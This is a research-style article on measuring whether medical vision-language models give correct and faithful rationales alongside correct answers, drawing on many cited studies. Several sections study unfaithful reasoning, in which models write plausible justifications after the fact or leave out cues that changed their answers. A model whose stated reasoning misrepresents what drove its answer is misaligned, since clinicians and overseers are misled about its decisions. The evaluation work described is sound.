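None of these steps detects a clue inside the image, such as an arrow or a caption, because steps 2 and 3 remove the clue along with the image and a swap replaces both. Someone has to look for these clues and either erase them, where that is safe, or drop the case. Wang and colleagues found that only 15 of their 65 cases with revealing text could be repaired directly.

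Screening removes most candidate questions. Wang and colleagues built the MedQA-MM test set from 4,432 questions in three datasets and kept 1,000, or 22.6%. At that rate, an evaluator who wants 200 screened cases needs to start with about 885. On the screened set, accuracy fell to 5.2% with the question and options but no image, and to 12.3% with the options only.

The surviving cases are also very hard. Models given the full input averaged 26.6% on MedQA-MM, so 200 cases would yield only about 53 correct answers with rationales to grade. If the questions have five options and models guess evenly, roughly 69% of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. The true share is probably lower, because accuracy without the image was 5.2%, well below chance, which suggests that models tend to guess tempting wrong options. But a CRA measured on such a set would still depend heavily on lucky answers.

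Filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions. When a question has a wrong reference answer or an unsuitable image, models fail on it with or without the image, so it may pass a screen for questions that models can't solve from text. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors on MedQA-MM and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, 21 to failures of reasoning, and 15 to failures of visual understanding. A physician should therefore review the cases that pass screening before anyone uses them to grade rationales.

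These drawbacks are one reason to report the text-solvable cases separately rather than discard them. A model can also solve a case from the text and still explain the image correctly, just as the model in the pneumothorax example could have relied on the chest tube and still described the line correctly. Screening shows only that the answer didn't require the image, and the model may still have used it. Real patients also come with histories, so a test with no text-solvable cases would be unlike clinical practice.

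If CRA is 85% on cases that need the image and 55% on cases that models can solve from text, then many of the bad rationales come from answers that never required a correct reading of the image. If CRA is equally low in both groups, text shortcuts are unlikely to be the main explanation. The evaluator should then check how many of the correct answers on the cases that need the image could be luck before concluding that the model describes images badly.

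## Asking for the rationale and testing whether it determined the answer

Text shortcuts and lucky guesses explain some of the wrong rationales that come with correct answers. Another cause is post-hoc rationalization, in which the model chooses an answer and then writes a plausible justification for it. For example, a model that picks "pneumonia" because the history mentions fever and cough may then describe a white patch in the right lung, since X-rays of pneumonia often show one. If this patient's patch is in the left lung, the answer is correct but the rationale is wrong.

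Nam and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such rationalization is common. To detect it, an evaluator can ask for the rationale in a way that rules out some explanations, then change the input or the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

### Ways of asking for a rationale

A VLM generates its response one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the input and the text so far. A rationale can therefore influence the answer only if the rationale comes first.

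| Format | Could the written rationale have influenced the answer? | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then answer, in one response | Yes, but it may not have | Whether the rationale is correct and, with further tests, whether the answer depends on it |
| Answer, then rationale, in one response | No | How well the model justifies an answer it has just given |
| Labelled sections | Only sections written before the answer | Whether an error lies in the image description, the medical knowledge or the reasoning |
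| One reason per option | Only if the reasons come first | Whether the model has sound grounds for rejecting the wrong options |
| Second call that supplies the chosen answer | No | How well the model can justify an answer that someone hands it |

A rationale written after the answer can still be faithful, because the model may have relied on a finding without writing it down and then reported it accurately. Many current models also produce a long reasoning text before the visible response, so a response that opens with the answer may still follow extensive reasoning. The evaluator should record that text or switch it off where possible.

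Labelled sections, like those in the GPT-4V prompt, don't guarantee that the model worked through them in order. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which provides reasoning examples for training medical VLMs, starts each example with the visible findings and ends with a justification of the answer. But the model that drafted these examples received the correct answer in its prompt, so it had the answer before it described the findings.

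Asking for one reason per option gives the judge more to check, but it also changes the task, and in the Spanish exam study it changed some of the answers.

In September 2026, Kim, Kim and Goebel's *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* used the second-call design to study quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The study tested four text-only language models. It took the option whose wording the model assigned the highest probability as the answer, then had the model write a rationale for it. The rationale cannot have produced the answer, because the answer was fixed before the model wrote the rationale.

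In one of their cases, a patient with pancreatic cancer has nerve pain that extra morphine doesn't relieve. The original model and its quantized version both chose the correct treatment, but the quantized model's rationale also claimed, without support, that the patient's morphine and lactulose (a laxative) may have contributed to the nerve pain. Scoring only the answers would have shown no difference between the two models.

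### Answer first or rationale first

At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, compared the two orders on non-medical images. They gave two open VLMs the same instructions and changed only whether the rationale or the answer came first. Some of their results, without extra training, were:

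| Model and task | Score, rationale first | Score, answer first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, easier general-knowledge questions | 86.2% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognising that an image contradicts a sentence | 79.2% | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing which of two images fits the first caption | 71.5% | 42.5% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, choosing which of two images fits the second caption | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.7% |

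The second row uses F1, which penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms, and the other rows use accuracy.

Liang and colleagues argue that if explanations reflect the model's reasoning, the order of answer and explanation should hardly affect the answer, so large differences suggest that the explanations are not tied to the decision. The opposite reading seems at least as natural, because if writing the rationale first helps the model work out the answer, moving it after the answer should change some answers. A model whose rationales have no effect on its answers would give the same answers in both orders.

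The last row of the table shows that agreement can result from a fixed habit. LLaVA-1.5's answers barely changed with the order because it almost always chose the first image, whatever the caption. It was therefore right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and almost never when the second was.

CRA scores aren't comparable between models tested in different formats, because changing the order of the answer and rationale can change which answers are correct, and CRA covers only correct answers. Rationale-first responses also caused more formatting problems. Qwen2.5-VL sometimes wrote that none of the options applied, or wrapped its response in code formatting that a simple program couldn't read. If the program marks unreadable answers as wrong, CRA excludes those cases even when the intended answer was correct.

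Extra training made the two orders agree more often, but it did not always make the explanation fit the answer. For example, when asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, the trained LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "air traffic" but then explained that the vehicles were passenger shuttles, which was the reason for a different option.

### Changing the question or the image

A more direct way to detect rationalization is to plant something that could influence the answer and see whether the rationale mentions it. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, using 1,000 chest X-rays that experts had annotated. A radiologist wrote 32 questions about findings, severity, device position and differences between the two sides of the chest.

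Moll and colleagues had each model answer a question with the original input and then with an altered one. Two of the five alterations added text, either another radiologist's opinion or a statement of the supposed correct answer. The other three added a heat map, a bounding box or a black box to the image. Some of these cues pointed to the right answer and others were misleading.

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether an X-ray shows lung congestion. The prompt then adds that another radiologist suspects congestion, and the model answers "yes" and describes fluid in the lungs. The image is the same, so the added opinion probably changed the answer, but a rationale that mentions only the fluid omits it.

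A language model scored the reasoning on clinical fidelity (whether it mentions the key observations without inventing findings), causal attribution (whether it reports the influence of the alteration) and confidence calibration (whether its tone matches its clinical quality). The proprietary models, three versions of Gemini 2.5, scored 25.0% on causal attribution, while the open-source models scored 1.4%. The gap in clinical fidelity was much smaller (36.1% against 31.7%).

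Four radiologists also scored a sample of the reasoning. The automatic scores agreed well with theirs on attribution (rank correlation 0.670), moderately on fidelity (0.387) and hardly at all on confidence (0.091). The attribution result is therefore fairly solid, but the small fidelity gap could partly be an artifact of the automatic scoring.

Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that VLMs' explanations rarely mentioned subtle image biases that had influenced the model, even when the model was specialised for reasoning. The explanations mentioned explicit text biases more often. So visual shortcuts, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray, may be the hardest to detect from the rationale.

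Moll and colleagues point out that acknowledging a cue doesn't make the rest of the rationale correct. A rationale can cite a colleague's opinion as a factor and still misdescribe the lungs. The test also covers only the cues that researchers plant.

An evaluator can instead alter the finding that should determine the answer. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) starts with X-rays on which experts have marked the region that shows a finding, and asks the model whether the finding is present. An image-editing model then changes that region, and the benchmark keeps only cases where the edit shows that the region determines the model's answer. An evaluator could test a rationale the same way, by editing out the finding it cites and asking the question again. This is more specific than removing the whole image, which shows only that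 something in it mattered. However, chest X-rays are currently the only type of medical image for which both expert markings and a suitable editing model are publicly available.

### Changing the reasoning

Other tests edit the model's reasoning instead of the image. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed one step at a time from the reasoning of models answering medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removals improved answers about as often as they made them worse. This suggests that most steps were not needed, but it may understate the role of the reasoning as a whole, because if two steps each support the same answer, removing only one changes nothing.

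*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) combined three tests and covered 14 language models and four sets of medical questions without images.

In the first test, the researchers changed a detail in the question, such as the patient's age, the severity of a condition or whether a symptom was present. In one case, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases.

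An unchanged answer was usually not a mistake, since two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. The reasoning was more telling, because it mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a good explanation needn't repeat a patient's age if it has no bearing on the question. But an explanation that still discusses the acute form of a disease after the question has changed to the chronic form clearly doesn't address the question asked.

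In the second test, the researchers damaged the reasoning by cutting off half of it, deleting a step, altering a number, inserting an irrelevant sentence or swapping two steps, then had the model continue to an answer. Average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. The third test removed the instruction to reason step by step, which made almost no difference for the median open model (0.4 points in favour of answering directly).

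Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by prompting the model to make its final answer follow from its written steps, and to revise the steps if it did not. GPT-4o-mini's answers then changed slightly more often after edits that should matter (from 3.2% to 4.4%), but also after edits that should not (from 1.2% to 2.5%). The prompt therefore made the answers a little less stable without making them respond selectively to the edits that should matter. It had little effect on Qwen2.5-14B. These results cover only two models, but evaluators shouldn't assume that an instruction to reason honestly will produce a faithful rationale.

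Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, got a much more favourable result with two medical VLMs. They changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", put the edited text in place of the original, and had the model write only the answer. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning changed only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, respectively.

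The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a model may well follow an altered rationale even if it doesn't need a rationale to reach its answer. When Xu and colleagues deleted a step, the model still had the question and could work out the answer again. Bhowal and colleagues changed the reasoning to contradict the original answer, so the model had to either follow the text or ignore it.

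Bhowal and colleagues also used different questions, mostly yes/no questions about radiology images, and LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words. If the model is asked whether the heart is enlarged and writes that it is, its reasoning nearly states the answer. An answer that follows this reasoning shows that the model uses its own text, but not that the text produced the original answer. The model could have arrived at "yes" first, generated a sentence to match, and then taken "yes" from that sentence.

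Whether the models followed the edited text also depended on how the researchers presented it. When they labelled it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. Even when the text appeared as the models' own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed changes from left to right or the reverse in only 17.2% of cases and MedGemma in 47.4%. A rationale that names the correct side may therefore be weak evidence of which side the model relied on. An average across kinds of finding would hide this, so results for each kind are worth reporting separately.

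### Inferring the answer from the reasoning alone

A simpler test is whether the rationale supports the answer at all. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used a program to remove any sentence in the reasoning that simply restated the final choice. They then gave three judge models the question, the options and the remaining reasoning, but not the image or the tested model's answer. Each judge chose the option the reasoning supported, or marked the reasoning as too vague or contradictory to support any. The reasoning counted as consistent if the majority verdict matched the tested model's answer.

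Hiding the image matters because a judge who can see it might answer the question directly and credit the reasoning with a conclusion it doesn't support. Subtracting the consistent and insufficient verdicts from 100% gives the share of rationales that pointed to a different option:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Supports the model's answer | Insufficient | Supports another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
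| MedAD-R1 | 95.1% | 97.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.8% | 92.2% | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 56.9% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | 62.2% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 2.2% |

LLaVA-Med scored low almost entirely because its reasoning was too vague to support any option. Its reasoning contradicted its answer less often than the other three models' did. Reporting only the 31.5% would give the impression that the model regularly argues for one option and picks another.

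A rationale can support the model's answer and still be wrong. MiMo-VL-7B's reasoning supported its answer 94.6% of the time, but when the same judges could see the image, they found the visual evidence sound in only about half the cases. For CRA, this test can check whether a rationale supports the answer, but an evaluator still has to check whether the rationale is true. The figures above also include wrong answers, so the evaluator would need to recalculate them for correct answers only.

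The test also does not measure faithfulness, because a justification written to fit a known answer should pass easily. This is a particular concern for MedAD-R1. The model that wrote its training examples had the correct answer in its prompt, although it was instructed to start from the image and human reviewers checked the results.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training the model further. A reward for correct answers raised accuracy from 90.9% to 92.8% but lowered consistency slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. Adding a reward for reasoning that fits the image and supports the answer raised accuracy to 95.1% and consistency to 97.3%. The model could earn the additional reward only when its answer was correct, so the training favoured cell A (correct answer and rationale) over cell B (correct answer, incorrect rationale), which is close to training for a high CRA.

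Kim and colleagues used a variant in which the model itself had to recover its earlier answer from the question, the options and its rationale. On one dataset, quantization raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 36.8% but lowered the share of answers recovered from 90.4% to 56.5%. They interpret this as evidence that the rationales stopped supporting the answers.

The control experiment complicates that interpretation. Without any rationale, models under ordinary quantization recovered their original answer only 39.6% of the time. Under a different quantization method, designed to preserve explanations, they recovered it 75.7% of the time without the rationale and 88.5% with it. The rationale added 17 points under ordinary quantization and 13 under the new method, which had less room to improve. Much of the gap between the two methods evidently came from how consistently the models gave the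 same answer to the same question, regardless of the rationale.

An evaluator can avoid this confusion by using separate judges, as Zhang and colleagues did, and by also running those judges without the rationale. The second step is essential for questions with a detailed case history, because a judge may be able to guess the answer from the history without seeing the image or the rationale.

### Correct or incorrect, faithful or unfaithful

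A chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The fluid is on the right, where it blunts the normally sharp angle at the base of the lung. The X-ray is also labelled "portable", because staff took it at the bedside when the patient was too ill to move. In each row below, the model correctly answers "pleural effusion".

| | What the rationale says | What determined the answer |
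|---|---|---|
| **Correct and faithful** | Fluid blunts the angle at the base of the right lung | The blunted angle on the right |
| **Correct but unfaithful** | Fluid blunts the angle at the base of the right lung | The word "portable", which the model associates with effusions |
| **Incorrect but faithful** | There is fluid at the base of the left lung | A shadow of breast tissue on the left, which the model mistook for fluid |
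| **Incorrect and unfaithful** | There is fluid at the base of the left lung | The word "portable" |

CRA distinguishes the first two rows from the last two, but not the rows within either pair. Two models could both have a CRA of 80% even if all of one model's correct rationales were faithful and none of the other's were.

A low CRA doesn't identify the cause either. If the rationales are incorrect but faithful, the model needs to get better at reading images. If they are also unfaithful, better image reading may not help, because the model didn't base its answer on the finding it described. In the example, erasing the breast shadow would change the answer in the third row but not in the fourth.

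An evaluator can run the same kind of test on the correct rationales. Suppose 80 of 100 correct answers have correct rationales, and editing the cited finding out of the image changes the answer in 50 of those 80. CRA is 80%, but only 50% of correct answers both have a correct rationale and depend on the finding it cites. The other 30 rationales may still be faithful, because the image may contain other evidence for the same diagnosis. For example, if a patient has fluid on both sides, the image still shows an effusion after the evaluator edits out the fluid on the right.

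Training can make rationales more correct but less faithful. Lee and colleagues trained models to judge whether images were persuasive, a non-medical task. Training on written rationales raised the share of rationales grounded in the image from 61.5% to 79.3%, but it lowered the models' sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence behind the rationale from 75.1% to 65.7%. If medical models respond the same way, a developer could raise CRA while making the answers less dependent on the evidence the rationales cite.

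### When a correct rationale did not drive the answer

A clinician can check a rationale even if it had no influence on the answer. For example, a radiologist who reads in the second row of the table that fluid blunts the right lung angle can confirm this on the image. The finding supports the diagnosis whether or not the model used it. Human experts also justify some decisions afterwards. A radiologist may recognise an effusion at a glance and only then show a colleague the sign that proves it.

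Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer, but their tests did not measure whether it does.

Whether a rationale helps depends partly on its content. A reader can check "the right lung angle is blunted" by looking at that part of the image, but "the overall appearance is typical of an effusion" names no specific feature to check. Whether it helps also depends on the reader, since a general practitioner who can't recognise a blunted angle has to trust the claim.

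The bigger risk is that a model may justify wrong answers just as convincingly. An evaluator can test for this with the second-call design by supplying an incorrect option as the chosen answer, asking for a rationale, and mixing the result with rationales for correct answers. If clinicians reject most of the rationales for incorrect options, checking a rationale gives them real protection against wrong answers, even when the model wrote it after the answer was chosen. If they accept many, a high CRA would offer little reassurance, because the model could produce a sound-looking rationale for a wrong diagnosis nearly as easily as for the right one.

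## Deciding what counts as a correct rationale

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax on the right. A thin line marks the edge of the lung, and no lung markings (the fine shadows of blood vessels) are visible between the line and the chest wall. The question offers five diagnoses: pneumothorax, pneumonia, pleural effusion, heart failure and a lung tumour. A VLM correctly answers "pneumothorax" and explains: "There are no lung markings along the left chest wall. Air around a lung has no markings, so this is a pneumothorax."

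The explanation names the wrong side and omits the line, but its medical fact is true and its conclusion follows from the finding it describes. Judges can't mark it consistently until the evaluator decides how much each of these points matters, and published scoring guides differ on most of them.

### One verdict or several

A single verdict of correct or incorrect is quick to give and produces a CRA directly, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Separate verdicts on the image findings, the medical knowledge and the inference, as in the GPT-4V study, show which part of the explanation is wrong. The pneumothorax explanation, for example, would fail on the findings and pass on the other two.

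The training data in *OpenMedReason* come with a separate test set of 1,500 questions, OpenMedReason-Bench, which divides rationales more finely. GPT-5-mini turns a reference rationale for each question into a checklist of single claims. Each claim belongs to perception (what the image shows), medical knowledge (general facts) or "rationale", the benchmark's name for the inferences that lead from the evidence to the answer. A judge then gives each claim two marks. Presence is 0 if the model's explanation doesn't address the claim, 1 if it does so vaguely and 2 if it does so clearly. Correctness is +1 for a correct statement, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 if there is nothing to judge. For each category:

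- Presence = sum of the presence marks / (2 × number of claims)
- Correctness = claims stated correctly / claims addressed
- Category score = presence × correctness

The trace score is the average of the three category scores.

Perception, inference and knowledge are worth scoring separately, as a test with blank images shows. When the researchers replaced the real images with blank ones, the accuracy of five models fell by about 25% (Gemini 3 Flash went from 72.0% to 54.9%), while their trace scores fell by 30–51%. Perception and inference scores fell by 32–76%, but knowledge scores fell by only 19–26%. A model can recite facts about a disease without seeing the patient's scan, so a good knowledge score is weak evidence that the explanation fits the patient. The researchers ran this test to verify that models can't solve the questions from text alone. It doesn't quite show that, because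 the models kept about three quarters of their accuracy, although guessing accounts for some of it.

Separate verdicts require a rule for inferences that follow from a misread image. OpenMedReason-Bench passes them because its judge assesses inferences on the explanation's own premises, which keeps one misreading from counting as two failures. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a guide for text responses that hasn't yet been tested for reliability, allows one error to lower several scores if it meets each score's definition separately. Either rule can work, but a pass on inference alone can't make a rationale correct, because an inference from a false finding gives a clinician no reason to accept the answer.

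For some questions, the inference itself needs to be scored in smaller parts. For breast imaging, the radiologist's rubric in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) has separate scores for interpreting each finding, for combining findings when benign and malignant signs conflict, and for justifying the final BI-RADS category. Separate scores are useful when a diagnosis depends on weighing several signs, but they would add little to the pneumothorax question.

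To calculate CRA, the evaluator has to combine the separate verdicts into one, for example with a weighted average. *Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives 10% of the weight to clarity, 10% to coherence, 40% to visual features and 40% to agreement with the reference answer. On its open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored 97.8 for clarity and 88.9 for coherence but only 40.5 for visual features and 34.7 for agreement with the reference, for a weighted total of 48.7. With equal weights, the total would have been about 65. Because models already write clearly, marks for clarity mostly raise every model's score.

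An average lets strength in one part of a rationale compensate for failure in another. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a benchmark of rare skin diseases, gives image interpretation 25 points out of 100, so an explanation could in principle misdescribe every visible feature of a rash and still score 75. For CRA, it makes more sense to require a pass on every part, because a rationale can be medically correct and still be wrong about the image.

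### Two grades or three

With only two grades, judges must mark every slightly flawed rationale as either "correct" or "incorrect". If they can also mark rationales as "partially correct", the evaluator can report both a strict CRA that counts these as incorrect and a lenient CRA that counts them as correct.

The difference can be very large. Busaranuvong, Saadati Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Infection-Reasoner*, trained a small VLM to decide from photographs whether a chronic wound was infected. A physician with more than 30 years of experience graded its rationales in 34 cases. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

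| Wounds | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Strict pass rate | Lenient pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected (14) | 3 | 10 | 1 | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| Uninfected (20) | 18 | 1 | 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All (34) | 21 | 11 | 2 | 61.8% | 94.1% |

The model explained infected and uninfected wounds about equally well on the lenient count, but it explained infected wounds poorly on the strict one. The strict count seems more informative because the physician identified real weaknesses, such as treating dead tissue or general redness as firm evidence of infection. These pass rates aren't quite CRAs, since the researchers chose cases in which the physician agreed with the reference label, and the model's answer could still be wrong in those cases.

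The grades also mean different things in different studies. In the wound study, a rationale that omitted a detail could still be "correct" if the omission didn't change the clinical interpretation. One such rationale didn't mention darkened skin around the wound's rim. The GPT-4V study's guide lists missing minor details under "partially correct", so the same rationale might well have been graded lower there.

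Rating rationales on a longer scale still requires a cut-off for which ones count as correct. In *Relational Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate rationales from 1 to 5 on three criteria, using general image benchmarks, not specifically medical ones. In their judge's instructions, "faithfulness" means accuracy about the image, not whether the rationale determined the answer. "Query-relevance" means support for the predicted answer, and "coverage" means completeness. For Qwen3-VL-8B with their method, the averages on one difficult benchmark were 3.10, 3.62 and 3.10. Averages like these can't be converted into a CRA, because an average of 3 could mean that every rationale scored 3, or that half scored 5 and half scored 1.

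### Whether omissions count

An explanation can leave out the decisive finding without containing a false statement. If the scoring ignores omissions, a model can score well by writing only "the image shows air around the lung." Penalizing every omission rewards a model for listing as many findings as possible, which gives clinicians more text to check.

Whether a correct rationale must also be complete matters because current models omit more than they get wrong. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, about 90% of the steps in most leading models' medical reasoning agree with established knowledge, but completeness is generally only 70–80%.

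Whether a score penalizes omissions can also change which model ranks higher. On OpenMedReason-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the accompanying data had a trace score of 77.8%, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model addressed more of the checklist in all three categories, but the average correctness of the claims each model addressed was 92.5% for the trained model and 93.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model had also learned from rationales produced in the same way as the references, so it was trained to mention the kinds of things the checklists contain.

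If an explanation is clear about every claim it addresses, presence × correctness in the trace score equals the share of all claims in the category that it states correctly. Leaving out a claim then lowers the score by the same amount as getting it wrong. But these errors are very different for a patient, because an explanation that names the wrong side of a pneumothorax may mislead the doctor, while one that doesn't mention the side prompts her to look.

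A reasonable compromise is to fail a rationale for omitting something essential but not for omitting a supporting detail. Jiang and colleagues take this approach on their five-point completeness scale. A rationale that omits one critical component scores at most 2, while one that omits only some supporting steps scores at least 3. OpenMedReason-Bench also labels each claim as "core" or "supporting", but its scoring formulas count both equally.

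Which findings are essential depends on the question. In the pneumothorax example, missing lung markings are enough to pick the diagnosis from the five options, because the other four diseases make parts of the lung look whiter. If the options also included a large bulla, an air-filled space inside the lung, missing markings would fit both diagnoses. The line would then be essential, because its shape and position help tell them apart. Evaluators should therefore decide which findings are essential for each case before judges see any rationales.

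### Whether one false statement fails the rationale

The strictest rule fails a rationale for any false statement. It is easy to apply and protects readers who can't tell which errors are harmless. But it penalises longer rationales. If each statement has an independent 98% chance of being true, a rationale with 5 statements is free of errors 90% of the time, and one with 20 statements only 67%. The rule may also fail most rationales from a model that diagnoses accurately. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning.

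The alternative is to grade an error by its possible consequences. Jiang and colleagues' accuracy scale gives a 3 to a response with minor inaccuracies that wouldn't mislead, a 2 to one with significant errors or plausible inventions, and a 1 to one with an error that could directly harm the patient. A rationale that names the wrong side should get a 1, because a doctor who acted on it might put a chest tube into the healthy side.

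Some guides list errors that no amount of good reasoning can offset:

- Jiang and colleagues add a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which strong scores elsewhere can't cancel.
- *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of diagnostic dialogue, awards up to 20 points for a well-supported chain of evidence, but 0 if the diagnosis contradicts the recorded information.
- *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which uses health records, has "MUST-NOT" criteria for forbidden shortcuts. In one case, a patient with liver disease had not had the fluid test needed to confirm or exclude an abdominal infection. Seven of 16 AI systems broke the rule by asserting that the infection had been excluded.

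Guides also need a rule for claims that are unsupported but not necessarily false, as in the last example. In the wound study, a GPT-5.1 rationale included warmth, which a photograph can't show. Busaranuvong and colleagues also used language models to check whether the image supported each sign a rationale mentioned, and they counted "uncertain" as unsupported. The average score was about 0.90 with two Gemini judges but 0.72 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which returned "uncertain" more often. Excluding uncertain signs would presumably have narrowed the gap. For CRA, a claim that the image could never support, such as warmth, should count as an error, while a claim that is hard to verify could go to a second judge.

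### Whether the rationale must rule out the other options

Some scoring guides require responses to consider alternative diagnoses, as doctors are taught to do. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, gives its top mark for differential diagnosis only if the response argues for and against each important alternative and states how to confirm or exclude it.

*OpenMedReason*, by contrast, has a verification step that rejects reference rationales that rely mainly on eliminating options or would support more than one option equally well. The second rule is the better minimum requirement for CRA. A rationale should give a reason to prefer the chosen answer to the others, but it can do that without discussing each of them. The missing lung markings already count against pneumonia, so a separate sentence about pneumonia would add little.

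Requiring a rationale to include explicit arguments about the alternatives is fair only if the prompt asked for them. Otherwise the score partly measures whether the model met a requirement that the prompt didn't state. Any claim a rationale does make about an alternative should meet the same standard as its other claims.

### Reference rationales and other correct routes

Judges usually compare a rationale with a reference. In the GPT-4V study, the reference was the journal's official explanation, written to teach readers. Larger benchmarks often build references from published articles. For *OpenMedReason*, a medical VLM drafted each rationale from the image, the article's text and the correct answer. GPT-5-mini then removed unsupported claims, and GPT-5 rejected any rationale with errors such as naming the wrong side of the body or inventing a measurement. An internist reviewed 100 of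 the test cases and found the reasoning faithful to the image's context in all of them.

That check suggests the references are true, but they can still be incomplete. Someone who captions a figure mentions what matters to the article and leaves out much of what the image shows. Gong and colleagues nevertheless have a language model check visual features against the caption alone. If the caption reads "right-sided pneumothorax" and a VLM correctly describes the line at the edge of the lung, the judge can't confirm the line and may treat it as invented. The reference answers also come from the captions, so 80% of the Med-CMR score depends on what the captions include.

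A reference can also contain more than a sound rationale needs. In one OpenMedReason-Bench question, the model must say whether a scan of a broken pelvis is normal or abnormal. Displaced fragments on the left are enough to show that it is abnormal, but the checklist also requires discussion of the right side, so an explanation that cites only those fragments loses marks. The checklist has no entry for findings that the model invents, so an explanation that described a nonexistent fracture elsewhere in the scan would lose no marks for it unless it contradicted a listed claim.

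The same diagnosis may have several correct rationales. When a patient is lying down, air from a pneumothorax can collect at the base of the lung and make the angle there look unusually deep and dark. If an X-ray shows both this sign and the pleural line, a rationale that cites either one is sound, but judges using a reference that mentions only the line would reject a rationale that cites the deep angle. Jiang and colleagues give credit for valid alternative reasoning that covers the same decisions. To apply this rule, judges need access to the image and enough expertise to recognise valid reasoning that isn't in the reference. If they find some, the evaluator should add it to the guide and re-mark the earlier rationales.

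A rationale can also be judged without a reference. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each claim has support elsewhere in the reasoning. In one example, a model cited real facts about a patient with enlarged veins in the scrotum but made a recommendation that a physician considered misdirected. The program found two unsupported claims and recommendations that depended on weak premises. A language model asked for an overall verdict may miss such problems because each sentence sounds plausible. However, this kind of check would probably pass the pneumothorax explanation, which is internally consistent but wrong about the image.

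### Scoring the pneumothorax explanation

Suppose the reference checklist for the pneumothorax question contains five claims:

1. Perception: a thin line marks the edge of the right lung.
2. Perception: there are no lung markings beyond the line on the right.
3. Perception: there is no fluid at the base of the lung (a supporting detail).
4. Knowledge: air around a lung has no markings.
5. Inference: the findings indicate a pneumothorax.

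The model's explanation omits claims 1 and 3. It addresses claim 2 but names the wrong side, and OpenMedReason-Bench treats the side as part of the finding, so the whole claim is incorrect. Presence for perception is therefore 1/3 and correctness is 0, which makes the perception score 0. Knowledge and inference each score 1, so the trace score is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 67%.

Suppose the judge for the Med-CMR score gives 1 out of 1 for clarity, 1 out of 1 for coherence and 4 out of 4 for agreement with the reference answer "pneumothorax", but only 1 out of 4 for visual features. The total is 7 out of 10.

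| Guide | Marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict single verdict | One false statement | Fails |
| Three parts, all must pass | Findings incorrect, knowledge and inference correct | Fails |
| Three parts, two must pass | The same | Passes |
| OpenMedReason-Bench trace score | Perception 0%, knowledge 100%, inference 100% | 67% |
| Med-CMR weighted score | 1/1, 1/1, 1/4, 4/4 | 70% |

Both numerical scores come to about 70%, although the explanation's only statement about this patient's X-ray is false.

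### Moving the threshold

Now suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions like this one, each with an equivalent checklist, and its explanations fall into five groups:

| Explanation | Cases | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| No errors or omissions | 50 | 100% |
| Omits only the supporting detail about fluid | 15 | 89% |
| Complete, but adds an old collarbone fracture that isn't there | 10 | 100% |
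| Names the wrong side and omits the line | 15 | 67% |
| Has the same faults, and the conclusion doesn't follow | 10 | 33% |

CRA then depends on the rule for passing:

| Rule | CRA |
|---|---|
| No false statements and no omissions | 50% |
| No false statements, but supporting details may be missing | 65% |
| Harmless false statements also allowed | 75% |
| At least two of the three parts correct | 90% |
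| Trace score of at least 95% | 60% |
| Trace score of at least 80% | 75% |
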